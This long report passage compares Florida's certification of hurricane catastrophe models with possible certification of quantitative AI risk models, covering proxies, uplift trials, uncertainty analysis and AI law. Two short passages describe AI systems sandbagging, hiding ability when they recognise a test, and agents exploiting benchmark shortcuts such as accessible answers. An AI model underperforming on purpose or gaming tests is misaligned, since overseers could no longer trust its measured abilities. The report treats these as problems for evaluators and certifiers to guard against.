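The auditors objected mainly to the method, and the scientists' own accounts later supported them. By 2010, two of the four scientists who met in Bermuda no longer stood by the estimates they had helped to produce. RMS and its allies blamed politics. The company's chief executive, Hemant Shah, later accused Florida of suppressing a credible view of risk to keep insurance affordable. Florida's politicians did want lower premiums.

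RMS had a better argument about the standards. It maintained that they required an average of all hurricanes since 1900, though Eagelfeld said that nothing in the rules absolutely barred a five-year model. If RMS was right, even a well-supported forecast would have failed. The current Standard M-1 lets developers choose a climate-adjusted version of the storm record, so a developer with good evidence that the risk has changed now has more room to use that evidence.

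The refusal kept the five-year rates out of models used directly in Florida rate filings, but it came after much of the market had adopted them. Reinsurers and the rating agency A. M. Best did not need the panel's permission to use the rates. St. John found that at least half a dozen reinsurers were setting prices with them by January 2006. A. M. Best had already decided to test insurers' finances against the five-year model.

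Florida's homeowners paid for this indirectly, because insurers pass on the cost of reinsurance. Gray puts that cost at up to a third or more of the premium in the coastal markets of Florida, Louisiana and Texas. State Farm added a $1.5 billion "frequency adjustment" to its potential hurricane losses. This required it to buy more reinsurance from its parent company and led to a 47% rate increase. Florida's regulators learned of the calculation about two years later. Allstate raised the losses from its long-term model by 41%, the kind of adjustment the current statute forbids in a rate filing.

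The best-known figure from the episode is $82 billion. According to St. John, this was the extra capital that the whole industry would have needed to pass A. M. Best's test with the new model. Pielke (2012), the blog of the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., gives it as the cost to Florida homeowners. Homeowners paid part of the cost of closing the capital gap, but they were not charged $82 billion.

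### What happened between 2006 and 2010

The RMS forecast implied at least 11 US hurricane landfalls by the end of 2010, most of them in Florida. Four came ashore, none of them in Florida. A study by Karen Clark's new company, reported in January 2010 (Pielke 2010), found that the losses predicted by short-term models had far exceeded actual losses. It concluded that such forecasts were not credible enough for setting prices or solvency standards.

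RMS replied that one quiet period could not disprove its forecast, and a calculation partly supports this. No major hurricane struck the United States in those five years. If such storms arrive independently at the long-term rate of 0.63 a year, the chance of none in five years is e^(−3.15), or 4.3%. At the forecast rate of 0.90 a year, it is e^(−4.5), or 1.1%. Five years without a major hurricane were unlikely at either rate, but about four times as likely at the long-term one. This favours the version Florida accepted, though someone with good reasons for the higher rate could reasonably keep it.

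RMS also revised its forecast. In 2008, it gave seven experts 30 counters each and asked them to spread the counters over 39 statistical models of hurricane activity. Their combined allocations lowered the rate of major landfalls from 0.90 to 0.80, which removed more than a third of the original increase. RMS told clients about the lower numbers in a confidential report the following April, too late for many insurers' reinsurance purchases that year. RMS denied publicising the increase more quickly than the decrease. But a broker told St. John that many firms that had immediately adopted the higher rates disregarded the reduction.

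Pielke, one of the seven experts, later replaced their choices with random numbers and got almost the same forecast, which led him to compare the panel to monkeys. The result may have more to do with the method than with the experts, because no one's opinion can change an average over 39 models very much. Most of the judgement therefore lay in choosing the 39 models, and a reviewer who checked only the experts' qualifications would have missed this.

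### Truthiness and political tools

In *The Truthiness about Hurricane Catastrophe Models*, Weinkle and Pielke (2017) question two assumptions behind the demand that insurance prices reflect the "true" risk: that science can measure the risk accurately, and that the measurement should decide the price. They apply the word "truthiness" to this demand, using the comedian Stephen Colbert's term for something that feels true but may not be.

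Dusseau et al. (2026) report that Weinkle and Pielke looked at five models' estimates of a 1-in-100-year hurricane loss and found that the 95% confidence bands together spanned $33 billion to $192 billion. That range includes each model's own uncertainty, so the central estimates were closer together. Still, a regulator could not treat any one model's estimate as the true risk just because that model had passed certification.

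The Florida Commission can reply that it never promised agreement, because it defines "accurate" as meeting the standards. That answers the charge that it broke its own rules, but leaves open whether science can measure the risk.

The second assumption raises a different problem, because even a perfect loss estimate would not settle who should pay. A legislature could charge coastal owners the full expected cost or have taxpayers cover some of it. That choice remains with the legislature after a model is certified, but a certified estimate can make one option look like the only scientific one.

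Weinkle argues in her doctoral thesis, *The Prediction Racket* (2013), that because nobody has a means to judge the scientific quality of the models, they serve in rate-setting only as political tools with which each side supports the rates it prefers. Pielke's blog also relays her finding that the estimated probability of a category 5 hurricane hitting Florida had doubled between filings in several models. The storm record can't easily show which estimate is right, because three category 5 landfalls since 1900 are compatible with a rate of either 0.015 or 0.03 a year.

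Reviewers have caught coding errors and found specific faults in how RMS derived its five-year rates, so "no means" is too strong. But they lack a way to rank the models that pass.

The paper *Catastrophe Models* proposes a way to test whether a complicated private model adds anything to a simple public calculation. Analysts would take losses from past disasters, adjust them for later changes in society and publish the result as a benchmark. A catastrophe model would have skill only if it predicted losses better than the benchmark, and the margin would measure how much. But major hurricanes are so infrequent that luck could determine for decades whether a model beats the benchmark.

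In a different comparison, researchers involved in the panel's work combined nine published wind models, four treatments of surface friction, nine damage functions and three ways of setting storm frequency into 972 complete models, to see how widely loss costs in each county varied with the choice of method. According to Colodny Fass' *Florida Legislature Hosts Catastrophe Risk Modeling Presentation*, results from three of five developers consistently fell within the resulting range, and the university's public model gave much higher losses. A result inside the range shows that a model resembles other published methods, which could all share the same mistake.

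### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. In *Experts, regulatory capture, and the “governor's dilemma”*, Weinkle (2020) sees a subtler form of it in hurricane science. She argues that the insurance industry directs, funds and validates much of the research on hurricane risk, so its interests take priority before any regulator sees a model.

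The Bermuda meeting fits this account well. The scientists were there for a conference that the insurance industry sponsored. One of them, Mark Saunders, ran an industry-funded forecasting centre that promoted its predictions as a way for insurers to raise profits. St. John reports that all four were among the scientists who believed hurricane activity was rising and that models could predict the change.

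The Florida Commission's conduct in 2007 is less consistent with industry influence. It forced the withdrawal of a model that insurers wanted, and in September it rejected nearly all the changes to its standards that private developers had suggested (Colodny Fass' *Florida Commission On Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology Holds 2-Day Meeting* (2007)). One year's decisions cannot rule out influence at other times, and the rejected changes may have been minor.

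There is also evidence against the opposite suspicion, that the panel serves politicians who want low premiums. In August 2007, the panel accepted the university's model, although an RMS executive had said in May that it estimated higher losses than every other model.

None of this fully answers Weinkle's argument, which is about the science that reaches the panel. Independent members who rely on industry-funded research could still reach conclusions that favour the industry. The ban on private contact with developers does not address this, but public funding for rival research might.

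### Designing a model to pass

Developers know the standards in advance and see many of the same test storms and invented buildings from one review to the next. They could adjust a model until it does well on those tests without improving its estimates for real houses. Auditors supervise live runs and ask about strange results to prevent this, but these precautions might not catch a developer who had tuned the model carefully.

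In the clearest documented case of designing a model to pass certification, RMS withdrew its five-year version from review and openly kept two versions of the model. PropertyCasualty360 (2007) reported that RMS advised clients to use the long-term version to comply with Florida's rules and the standard five-year version to manage their actual risk. The panel therefore certified a model that its own developer considered too optimistic. The certified version did better over the next five years, but when a rule leads a developer to make a special version for the regulator, that version will not always be the better one.

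Members saw that people might confuse the accepted version, 6.0a, with the withdrawn 6.0. Eagelfeld proposed that RMS always give the model's name and version number. The panel left it to RMS to distinguish the two versions.

Insurers can also exploit the system by choosing whichever certified model supports the premium they want to charge. Heitfield (2026) explains this incentive with a simple model of the market in *Model Uncertainty and the Pricing of Hurricane Risk in Florida*, a Federal Reserve working paper. Suppose one accepted model gives a loss cost of $2 per $1,000 and another gives $3, and the regulator caps hurricane premiums at 20% above the modelled loss. On a $300,000 house, the cap is $720 with the first model and $1,080 with the second. An insurer that wants to charge more will file with the second, whatever it believes about the risk.

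Heitfield then compared the loss costs of seven accepted models with average premiums in 560 Florida ZIP Codes in 2019 and 2021. Premiums were higher where the models disagreed more, even after he allowed for expected losses, house prices and other differences. He estimates that if the disagreement had been 10% smaller in 2021, a typical homeowner would have paid $50 to $90 less a year.

Selective filing is one possible explanation. Another is that insurers charge extra because they dislike uncertainty, and Heitfield cannot separate the two with his data. If insurers are picking the model that suits them, the state could require them to use a blend of several, and Florida's flood rules already allow an average. A blend would help less if insurers are charging for uncertainty, which better science might reduce.

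### Few developers, but different answers

Certification could also harm competition by favouring firms that can afford the review. Karen Clark & Company, accepted under the 2017 standards, was the first new private developer to join the accepted list since the 1999 standards. Aon's Impact Forecasting followed under the 2019 standards.

But the review is only part of the cost of entering the market. In 2006, Florida's regulator estimated that building a private model would cost $8 million to $15 million, before annual upkeep. The number of accepted developers also rose, from four under the 2001–2005 standards to six under those of 2023. The same few firms might well dominate even without certification, because insurers and reinsurers prefer models that their business partners already use.

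The accepted models have not converged on one answer, which suggests that developers have not simply copied models that passed before. Heitfield attributes the differences mainly to developers' assumptions and judgements, since all the models start from the same storm record. This variety has some value because, if every insurer used the same model, a single mistake about storm rates could leave them all short of capital after the same hurricane.

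### Documented and assumed benefits

Public disclosure is the benefit of certification with the best evidence outside the audit reports. Heitfield took his loss costs from forms that developers had filed with the Florida Commission, and he credits the Commission with a high level of transparency. Few other places publish comparable information. Dusseau and colleagues, who remark that little is published about whether catastrophe models work, compared average yearly flood losses across seven developers. The Florida Commission had released flood submissions from only three of them.

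The system has been fairly inexpensive to run. The panel spent just over $4 million in its first 12 years, which covered 128 meetings and 52 audits, among other things. That is about half the lowest estimate for building one private model, but it excludes what developers spent preparing for the reviews.

Other states also benefit. Gray found that almost every other coastal state follows the panel's lead, and some went further in the dispute over short-term rates. In 2014, South Carolina's insurance department barred insurers from setting property rates with any model that used only storms from a recent or warm period.

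It is much harder to show that review has made certified models predict losses better. A fair test would need similar models that nobody had reviewed, but nearly all the leading developers have gone through Florida's process. The long-term and five-year versions of the RMS model are the closest comparison, but they differed mainly in one assumption over one quiet period.

It is also hard to tell whether certification made insurers safer. It may have helped prevent mass insolvencies in 2004 and 2005, but since Hurricane Andrew insurers had also raised premiums and deductibles and bought more reinsurance, and Florida had tightened its building codes. Catastrophe models influenced many of those decisions, but insurers would probably have used the models even if no public body had checked them.

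## Applying the same tests to AI hazard proxies and risk models

After a hurricane, the developer of a hurricane model can compare it with insurers' claims, even if the claims are few and messy. People who model catastrophic harm from AI have no such losses to check against, but they do have AI systems' test scores, experts' estimates and some data on ordinary crimes such as ransomware attacks. A reviewer can apply many of Florida's tests to models built from this evidence.

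### Proxies, threat models and risk models

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines a hazard as the source of a risk and harm as the bad outcome that follows. For AI, the hazard is often an ability, such as finding flaws in software. An AI hazard proxy uses a safe task to measure that ability or something close to it. A threat model sets out the steps by which a malicious person could turn the hazard into harm. A quantitative AI risk model assigns a number to each step and combines the numbers to estimate how much harm to expect.

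Suppose a website runs an online quiz with cash prizes, and its owner worries that players will cheat with AI. The hazard is an AI system's ability to answer quiz questions. The proxy is its score on questions from old quizzes, say 80%. In the threat model, a player decides to cheat, copies each question into the AI system, gets the right answer within the time limit, avoids detection by the site's check for suspicious play and wins.

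In the risk model, cheats make 200 attempts a year and, without AI, win 1% of the time by looking up answers. AI triples that to 3%. Each win costs the site $100 in prizes and refunds, so the expected yearly harm is 200 × 0.01 × 3 × $100 = $600, compared with $200 without AI.

This calculation does not use the proxy score of 80%. Someone had to judge that a system with that score would triple a cheat's chance of winning, and the old questions could not establish this because they came with no time limit and no check for cheating. Touzet and colleagues likewise say that an AI system's ability score is an input to a risk model, not its result.

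### How the parts correspond

| Catastrophe model | AI risk model | Quiz example |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue of simulated storms | Set of attack scenarios | One scenario, cheating with AI |
| Yearly rate of each storm | Attempts by attackers per year | 200 |
| Wind speed at the house | Proxy score | 80% on old questions |
| Vulnerability function | Step from proxy score to real-world success | From 1% to 3% |
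| Data on insured buildings | Data on targets and their defences | Time limit and check for cheating |
| Insured loss | Harm done | $100 per win |

The vulnerability function is the weakest match. A hurricane developer can fit its damage curves to claims from real houses, while an AI risk modeller usually has to ask experts what a test score implies. The score is also only a proxy for an ability that someone might use, whereas wind damages a house directly.

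Another difference is that attackers probably try more often when they expect to succeed, whereas a storm is no more likely to strike weak houses than strong ones. In an AI risk model, changing the estimated chance that an attack succeeds can therefore change the estimated rate of attempts.

### Nine models of cyber attacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of this kind, for scenarios ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success.

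An attack succeeds only if the attacker completes every step, such as getting into a network and then moving through it, so small gains at each step multiply. If an attack has five steps and each works 80% of the time, the attack succeeds 33% of the time. If AI raises each step to 90%, the attack succeeds 59% of the time.

The proxies came from two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts looked at a task and estimated each factor, assuming attackers had an AI system that could solve that task and all easier ones. They covered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, which required 50 estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons. They then discussed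 their answers and estimated again.

An AI system playing five different experts supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios. In seven of the nine models, expected damage was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

The models estimate expected yearly damage, which corresponds to a catastrophe model's average yearly loss. A regulator worried about catastrophe would also want an equivalent of the 1-in-200 loss. In the companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) concede that their method probably underestimates risks with a small chance of enormous harm, and they recommend modelling those separately.

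### Which of Florida's tests transfer

| Florida's test | Counterpart for AI | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and signed certificates | Sources, assumptions, experts' reasons and the people responsible | Yes |
| Repeatable results | Same inputs give the same harm estimate; repeated tests give similar scores | Yes |
| Enough simulated years (S-4) | Enough simulated draws and enough test tasks | Yes |
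| Sensitivity and uncertainty (S-2, S-3) | Which factors drive the estimate and its spread | Yes |
| Logical relationships (A-8) | For example, stronger defences never raise an attacker's success | Mostly |
| Fit to the historical record (S-1) | Estimates for a world without AI, compared with crime data | In part |
| Evidence for damage curves (vulnerability standards) | Trials of people with and without AI | In part |
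| Replication of known losses (S-5) | Comparison with past AI catastrophes | No |
| Comparison of long-run averages (S-6) | Past AI catastrophes run through the model | No |

Documentation is the easiest thing to require. Murray and colleagues have already published a full baseline model for one scenario and long extracts from the experts' reasoning. A certifier could ask every developer for the same material in the same layout, as Florida does with its forms.

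The risk calculation is easy to repeat, but test scores are less stable. They depend heavily on the chosen examples and the wording of the prompt, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Small benchmarks add sampling error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench's 40 tasks. If those tasks were a random sample of all similar tasks, the standard error would be √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 40), or about 8 percentage points. That is 14% of the score, but Florida allows at most 2.5% for a loss cost. A benchmark with the same score would need about 1,300 tasks to meet Florida's limit.

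The logic checks would have raised questions about the nine cyber models. The AI system that stood in for the experts sometimes estimated that attackers would gain less from an AI able to solve a harder task, even though such an AI could, by assumption, solve the easier ones too. One human expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of the figure without it.

Two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, were estimated to be less damaging with AI than without it. Murray and colleagues trace this partly to the AI estimator's ranges, which were narrower and less lopsided than the baseline ranges and so produced lower averages. They also report a rationale from the estimator's output, that current AI tools might slow down or mislead a skilled attacker. Since that is possible, a certifier should investigate such a result rather than automatically fail the model.

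Sensitivity and uncertainty analysis need no record of past catastrophes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, proposes them as a partial substitute for checking predictions against events. If a large change in one input hardly changes the result, an error in that input matters less. If different groups of experts lead to the same ranking of inputs, the model is at least consistent. Jackson and colleagues accept that a model could pass both checks and still misrepresent the risk.

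The tests that partly transfer to AI depend on experiments and on data about crime committed without AI. These data are poor, since victims often conceal attacks and criminals rarely publicise failures. The data will also become harder to find. Jackson and colleagues warn that as criminals adopt AI, nobody will be able to observe what attacks would have been like without it.

Experiments can fill some of the gap. For tasks too dangerous to test directly, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes scoring how similar a safe task is to the dangerous one on several dimensions. Researchers would first show that performance on the safe task predicts performance on similar tasks. Predicting performance on the dangerous task itself would still require extrapolation.

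AI risk models cannot be tested against known losses because the catastrophes they model have not happened. Jackson and colleagues note that nobody can show such a model is valid without these events, which the model is meant to help prevent.

An absence of events sets a weak upper limit on their rate. If a type of attack has not succeeded in 30 years, its yearly rate is below 0.1 with 95% confidence, because at that rate the chance of 30 years without a success is e^(−3), or 5%. This limit does not rule out an attack expected once in 11 years. It may also no longer hold, because most of those 30 years would predate capable AI.

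A version of the test does work for common crimes. If a model predicts that AI will raise yearly damage tenfold and consistent yearly data show no change, Murray and colleagues count that as significant evidence against the model in their methodology paper. But a correct prediction about ordinary ransomware would give a certifier much less reason to trust the model's estimate for a rare attack on a power grid.

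### An uncertainty analysis with four factors

The quiz model shows what a certifier could learn from uncertainty analysis. Suppose its four factors are independent and each is lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. A factor's log standard deviation measures how uncertain it is. If this is 0.8, the true value has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of e^0.8, or about 2.2, of the median.

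| Factor | Median | Log standard deviation | Log variance | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 200 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 19% |
| Success without AI | 1% | 0.6 | 0.36 | 10% |
| Uplift inferred from the proxy | 3 times | 1.2 | 1.44 | 42% |
| Harm per success | $100 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 29% |
| Yearly harm | $600 | 1.85 | 3.44 | 100% |

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the variances of independent quantities add. The total log variance is 3.44, so the log standard deviation is 1.85. Dividing and multiplying the median by e^(1.645 × 1.85), or about 21, gives a 90% range of $28 to $12,700. The mean is about $3,350, more than five times the median, because the highest possible values pull it up.

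Uplift has the largest share, so a certifier would ask about it first. They would ask who decided on "three times" and what evidence those people had seen. They would also ask whether other people had independently reached a similar figure, and whether anyone had run a trial in which some players had AI and others did not.

If such a trial halved the log standard deviation of uplift to 0.6, the total variance would fall by 31%, and the range would narrow from a factor of 21 to about 12.5 either way. Perfect knowledge of success without AI would narrow the range only to a factor of 18. After the trial, harm per success would account for the largest share of the remaining variance, at 42%, so the certifier would turn to the site's records of prizes and refunds.

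Each factor's share of the variance also depends on whether uncertainty is measured in the loss or in its logarithm. Florida's Form S-6 uses the loss. On that scale, uplift accounts for 11% of the variance, harm for 6%, attempts for 3% and success without AI for 1%. The remaining 79% comes from interactions, since a high uplift adds far more to the loss when cheats also make many attempts and each success is expensive. The ranking is the same on both scales, but a developer who reported only these figures could give the impression that no factor matters much, so a certifier would need to prescribe the scale.

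The assumption that the factors are independent is also questionable. If AI makes cheating easier, more people will probably try it. With a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of attempts and uplift, the variance rises by 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, and the top of the range becomes about 32 times the median instead of 21. The methodology paper acknowledges that the cyber models leave out a similar link between attackers' success and their numbers. Adding every link is laborious, because four factors have six possible pairs and ten factors have 45.

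A logic check would also find that the cheat's chance of winning exceeds 100% in about one simulated draw in 220, because lognormal factors have no upper limit. The developer would have to cap that chance.

These numbers are all invented, so they are not evidence about AI, and a different choice of standard deviations would put another factor first. Like Florida's version, the analysis would also miss a consistent error, such as assuming an uplift of three times when the true uplift is 30 times.

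Murray and colleagues found a disagreement of this kind. For ransomware attacks on small companies, the human experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in total damage than the AI estimator's did, in some cases more than ten times as large. An uncertainty analysis of either set of estimates alone would not have revealed the gap.

### Proxies compared with real outcomes

To judge an uplift estimate, a certifier would want studies that measure both a proxy and something closer to real use. One case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic warned that the model was a leap in hacking ability and gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their software.

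Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, a proxy for hazard. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, also found an improvement over earlier models, especially in simulated attacks with many steps.

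To measure the outcome, Epoch AI counted software flaws rated high or critical at 21 notable organisations. The count was 2.42 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.62 times the baseline in May.

The benchmarks and the count measure different abilities, although their results seem to agree. Most of the benchmarks test whether an AI system can exploit a flaw, and the count shows how many flaws people found. Spending rose at the same time, because Anthropic's programme offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding.

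One result supports this suspicion. Other AI tools had reportedly already searched curl, one of the most heavily audited code libraries, before Mythos Preview examined it. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model is much better than earlier ones at exploiting flaws, but that its improvement at finding them is unclear. A fairer test would give the old and new models the same code and budget.

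The episode also shows why a certificate should name an exact version. Some sceptics thought Mythos Preview was hardly better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI points out that some of the test results came from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, not from the stronger version that organisations received in April.

Proxies can also go out of date quickly. In late 2025, Murray and colleagues treated solving every Cybench task as something a future AI system might do. By June 2026, Epoch AI considered Mythos Preview to be essentially at the top of that benchmark. Cybench can no longer distinguish a model at that level from a better one, so a certifier would have to require a harder test.

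Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported in May that the early alarm about attacks looked excessive a month after Mythos's release. This is weak evidence about the hazard because the period was short and Anthropic had restricted access. In a risk model, it would help estimate the number of attempted attacks more than what an attacker using Mythos could achieve.

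Two trials in biology come closer to measuring uplift, because both compared novices who had AI with novices who did not. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Its headline figure is a 4.16-fold improvement (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this appears to be an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold, so a modeller who used 4.16 when multiplying probabilities would overstate the uplift by about a fifth.

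*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in a physical laboratory. Novices who used AI needed less time and fewer attempts to grow cells. But the paper warns that strong scores on knowledge tests may overestimate how much AI helps in the laboratory. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show manual skills that text cannot.

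A certifier should therefore not accept an estimate of uplift in laboratory work if it comes only from computer-based tests. The laboratory result itself applies only to novices using the AI systems of mid-2025, and people with more training in using AI might have gained more.

A score can also misstate how well a system performs the proxy task itself. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) examines tests in which AI systems use software tools and can find a shortcut, such as an accessible copy of the answer. In paired comparisons, such shortcuts inflated scores by 0.45 to 1.00. If the maximum score is 1, a shortcut could raise a system's score from zero to perfect even though it lacks the ability being tested. Florida's auditors inspect code and supervise live runs, and a certifier of AI proxies could similarly read records of how the system reached its answers.

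### What five other industries do

Touzet and colleagues compare risk modelling in five industries where failures can be very damaging. Each industry combines probability estimates with fixed requirements that apply however unlikely the event is.

| Industry | Probabilistic part | Fixed part |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Estimated frequency of core damage and radioactive release | The plant must withstand set accidents, such as a major pipe break |
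| Aviation | Ratings of how likely and how severe each hazard is | An aircraft must still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off |
| Cybersecurity | Simulated yearly losses in money | Severity scores for known flaws, largely ignoring how likely an attack is |
| Finance | The loss a portfolio should not exceed on, for example, 95% of days | Stress tests with a set recession or market crash |
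| Submarines | Occasional use for new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries | Verified evidence that the hull stays watertight and the boat can recover from flooding |

They conclude that regulators often make risk modelling compulsory, with international bodies setting the standards, and that no industry relies on probabilities alone. They argue that some AI harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, which would require proof that the system cannot cause them.

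That demand is stricter than aviation's. The US aviation regulator accepts a catastrophic failure rate below one per billion flight hours, according to the methodology paper by Murray and colleagues. Nobody can currently supply such a proof for an advanced AI system, because developers train these systems on data instead of designing each part. Touzet and colleagues acknowledge this and call for research into AI that people can verify.

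Fixed tests are possible now, though they fall short of proof. The quiz owner could require the site to catch a player who pastes in every answer within three seconds, whatever the risk model estimates. Passing would show only that the site catches that kind of cheat.

The US Navy's submarine programme presents a harder problem for certifying AI risk models. It does not accept probabilistic risk assessments as evidence for certification, because nobody can verify them. Florida certifies only that a developer built a model properly, not that any house is safe. An AI certifier could follow Florida only if it likewise distinguished a sound risk model from a safe AI system.

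### Attackers adapt

Attackers learn from failure, whereas a hurricane's path doesn't depend on what a model predicted. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, a filter blocks an attacker's first 100 fraudulent emails, and those failures help the attacker write the next email. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%. If the attacker learns, and the chance per attempt rises steadily from 1% to 3% over the 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 87%.

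Modellers can respond by updating their models often and forecasting only a short way ahead, as in the methodology paper, which has a horizon of about 12 months. They could also simulate how attackers and defenders react to each other, but Jackson and colleagues warn that this adds many uncertain parameters. Some participants in their workshop doubted that the field had the resources to keep up.

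The direction of the error is unclear because defenders adapt too. The nine cyber models include no new defences, which could make their estimates too high. Either way, Florida's four-year acceptance period would be too long for AI. A certificate could instead expire after a few months, or when a more capable system or a new type of attack appears.

### AI systems may behave differently under test

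Florida's auditors guard against developers who tune a model to pass. An AI system may itself recognise a test and perform worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. In the quiz model, a system that hid part of its ability might appear to triple a cheat's chances when it could raise them ninefold. The estimate of harm would then be a third of the correct figure, and the uncertainty analysis would not reveal the error.

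A certifier could vary the tests, make them resemble ordinary work, compare the results with records of real use, and treat a low score as a minimum. None of these steps would rule out sandbagging, and Touzet and colleagues concede that risk models may become less useful if AI systems do it routinely.

The problem could also affect the model's expert estimates. Jackson and colleagues point out that AI systems used in place of experts are closely related to the systems being assessed, so their estimates could have the same blind spots or become biased as the systems grow more capable. A certifier could require human estimates for the factors that account for the most variance, even if AI estimated the rest.

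### A certificate may lend false confidence

Workshop participants also worried that a very detailed model can look more accurate than its data allow. Touzet and colleagues warn that people tend to give numbers too much weight, especially precise ones. An official certificate could make both problems worse.

The best argument for using numbers anyway is that people can find out when the numbers are wrong. A prediction that damage will rise tenfold is easier to disprove than a prediction that it will rise "significantly", which almost any result could fit. Experts can also see exactly which number they disagree about.

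A certifier could limit the danger by approving a model only for a stated use. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models may give very different figures for yearly damage and still agree on which defence would reduce it most. Such models might be good enough for deciding what to fund first but not for deciding whether an AI system is safe to release. Any set of scenarios covers only some of the possible attacks, so the total is often closer to a minimum than to a full estimate of the damage.

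The certifier could also control how developers present their results. In the quiz example, it could require the owner to include the range of $28 to $12,700 whenever they publish the $600 figure.

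## Who could require and run certification of AI risk models

Certification matters to insurers because they cannot use an unapproved model in a Florida rate filing or a Solvency II capital calculation. An insurer that wants a higher premium or a lower capital requirement therefore has a reason to have its model reviewed.

AI developers in the United States have much less reason to have their risk models certified. By 4 November 2026, Congress had passed no law setting general rules for private AI systems, according to *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026). California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful models, but *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. If a reviewer rejected a developer's risk model, the developer could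 probably still sell its AI.

### What could make developers need a certificate

A legislature could forbid the release of a powerful AI system until a public body has certified the developer's risk model. This would be stricter than Florida's rule, because a Florida insurer can switch to another accepted model if one fails review. Developers would have a strong motive to cooperate, since every week of delay would cost them sales. But delays would also put heavy pressure on the reviewers, and a mistaken refusal would keep a useful product from the public.

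張 reports that at a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google would not promise to automatically hold back a model that had not passed independent safety tests. They also could not say clearly how large the risk of catastrophic harm was.

Certification required as a condition of release would come too late for some risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that catastrophic harm from some forms of misalignment (an AI system acting on aims its developer did not intend) is more likely to come from use inside the company than from customers' use. If that is right, a certifier who first saw the risk model just before release would miss the more dangerous period, so the law would have to cover internal use as well.

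A narrower statute could regulate the evidence developers report without restricting releases. Where a law already requires developers to report on catastrophic risk, it could also require them to base the report on a certified risk model. This is closer to what Florida does, where the panel decides which models may support a filing and the insurance regulator decides the rates. The certifier would not have to decide how much risk is acceptable. However, a developer might submit a crude model that passes easily, because the report would have no consequences for it.

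The Solvency II standard formula suggests a way to attach consequences to certification without a ban. Developers would have to follow a fixed set of safeguards by default, such as offering their most capable systems only to vetted customers. A developer with a certified risk model could apply for safeguards that better fit its own system. This would give developers a reason to seek certification, but also a reason to prefer risk models that show low risk, just as insurers prefer models that lower their capital requirements.

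Requiring certification through public procurement would need less legislation. A government department could write the requirement into its contracts, much as Florida's Catastrophe Fund has to apply the panel's findings, as far as feasible, to its own premiums. However, the requirement would apply only to developers that want government contracts, and a department that urgently wants the best system might waive it. A developer could also certify a cautious version for the government and sell a different one to other customers, much as RMS kept two versions of its hurricane model.

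An insurer could also require a certified risk model before agreeing to cover a developer. This would need no new law, but it would work only if developers need the insurance and insurers are willing to sell it.

### What AI law requires in December 2026

The European Union comes closest to regulating AI risk models. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show that they comply. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that don't meet the Act's requirements.

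| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Published July 2025 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Assessing risk | Developers model risk scenarios, then estimate the probability and severity of harm | Developers publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments | Developers publish a safety framework and file quarterly risk assessments |
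| Outside review | Outside evaluators test the AI model, with exceptions | Developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators | A state office and a research centre review the frameworks |
| Standard for the risk model | Methods must be at least "state of the art" | None | None |

The code calls for developers to build a risk model but sets no tests for it. An estimate can be a probability distribution, a risk score or a description in words. The code has no equivalent of Florida's sensitivity form or its 2.5% limit on sampling error. "State of the art" is a weak requirement in a young field, because the best available method may still be poor.

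The code requires outside evaluators to test what the AI system can do. Their tests supply the proxy scores but don't cover the step from those scores to expected harm. A developer may go without outside evaluators if its AI model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it searches and cannot find anyone qualified.

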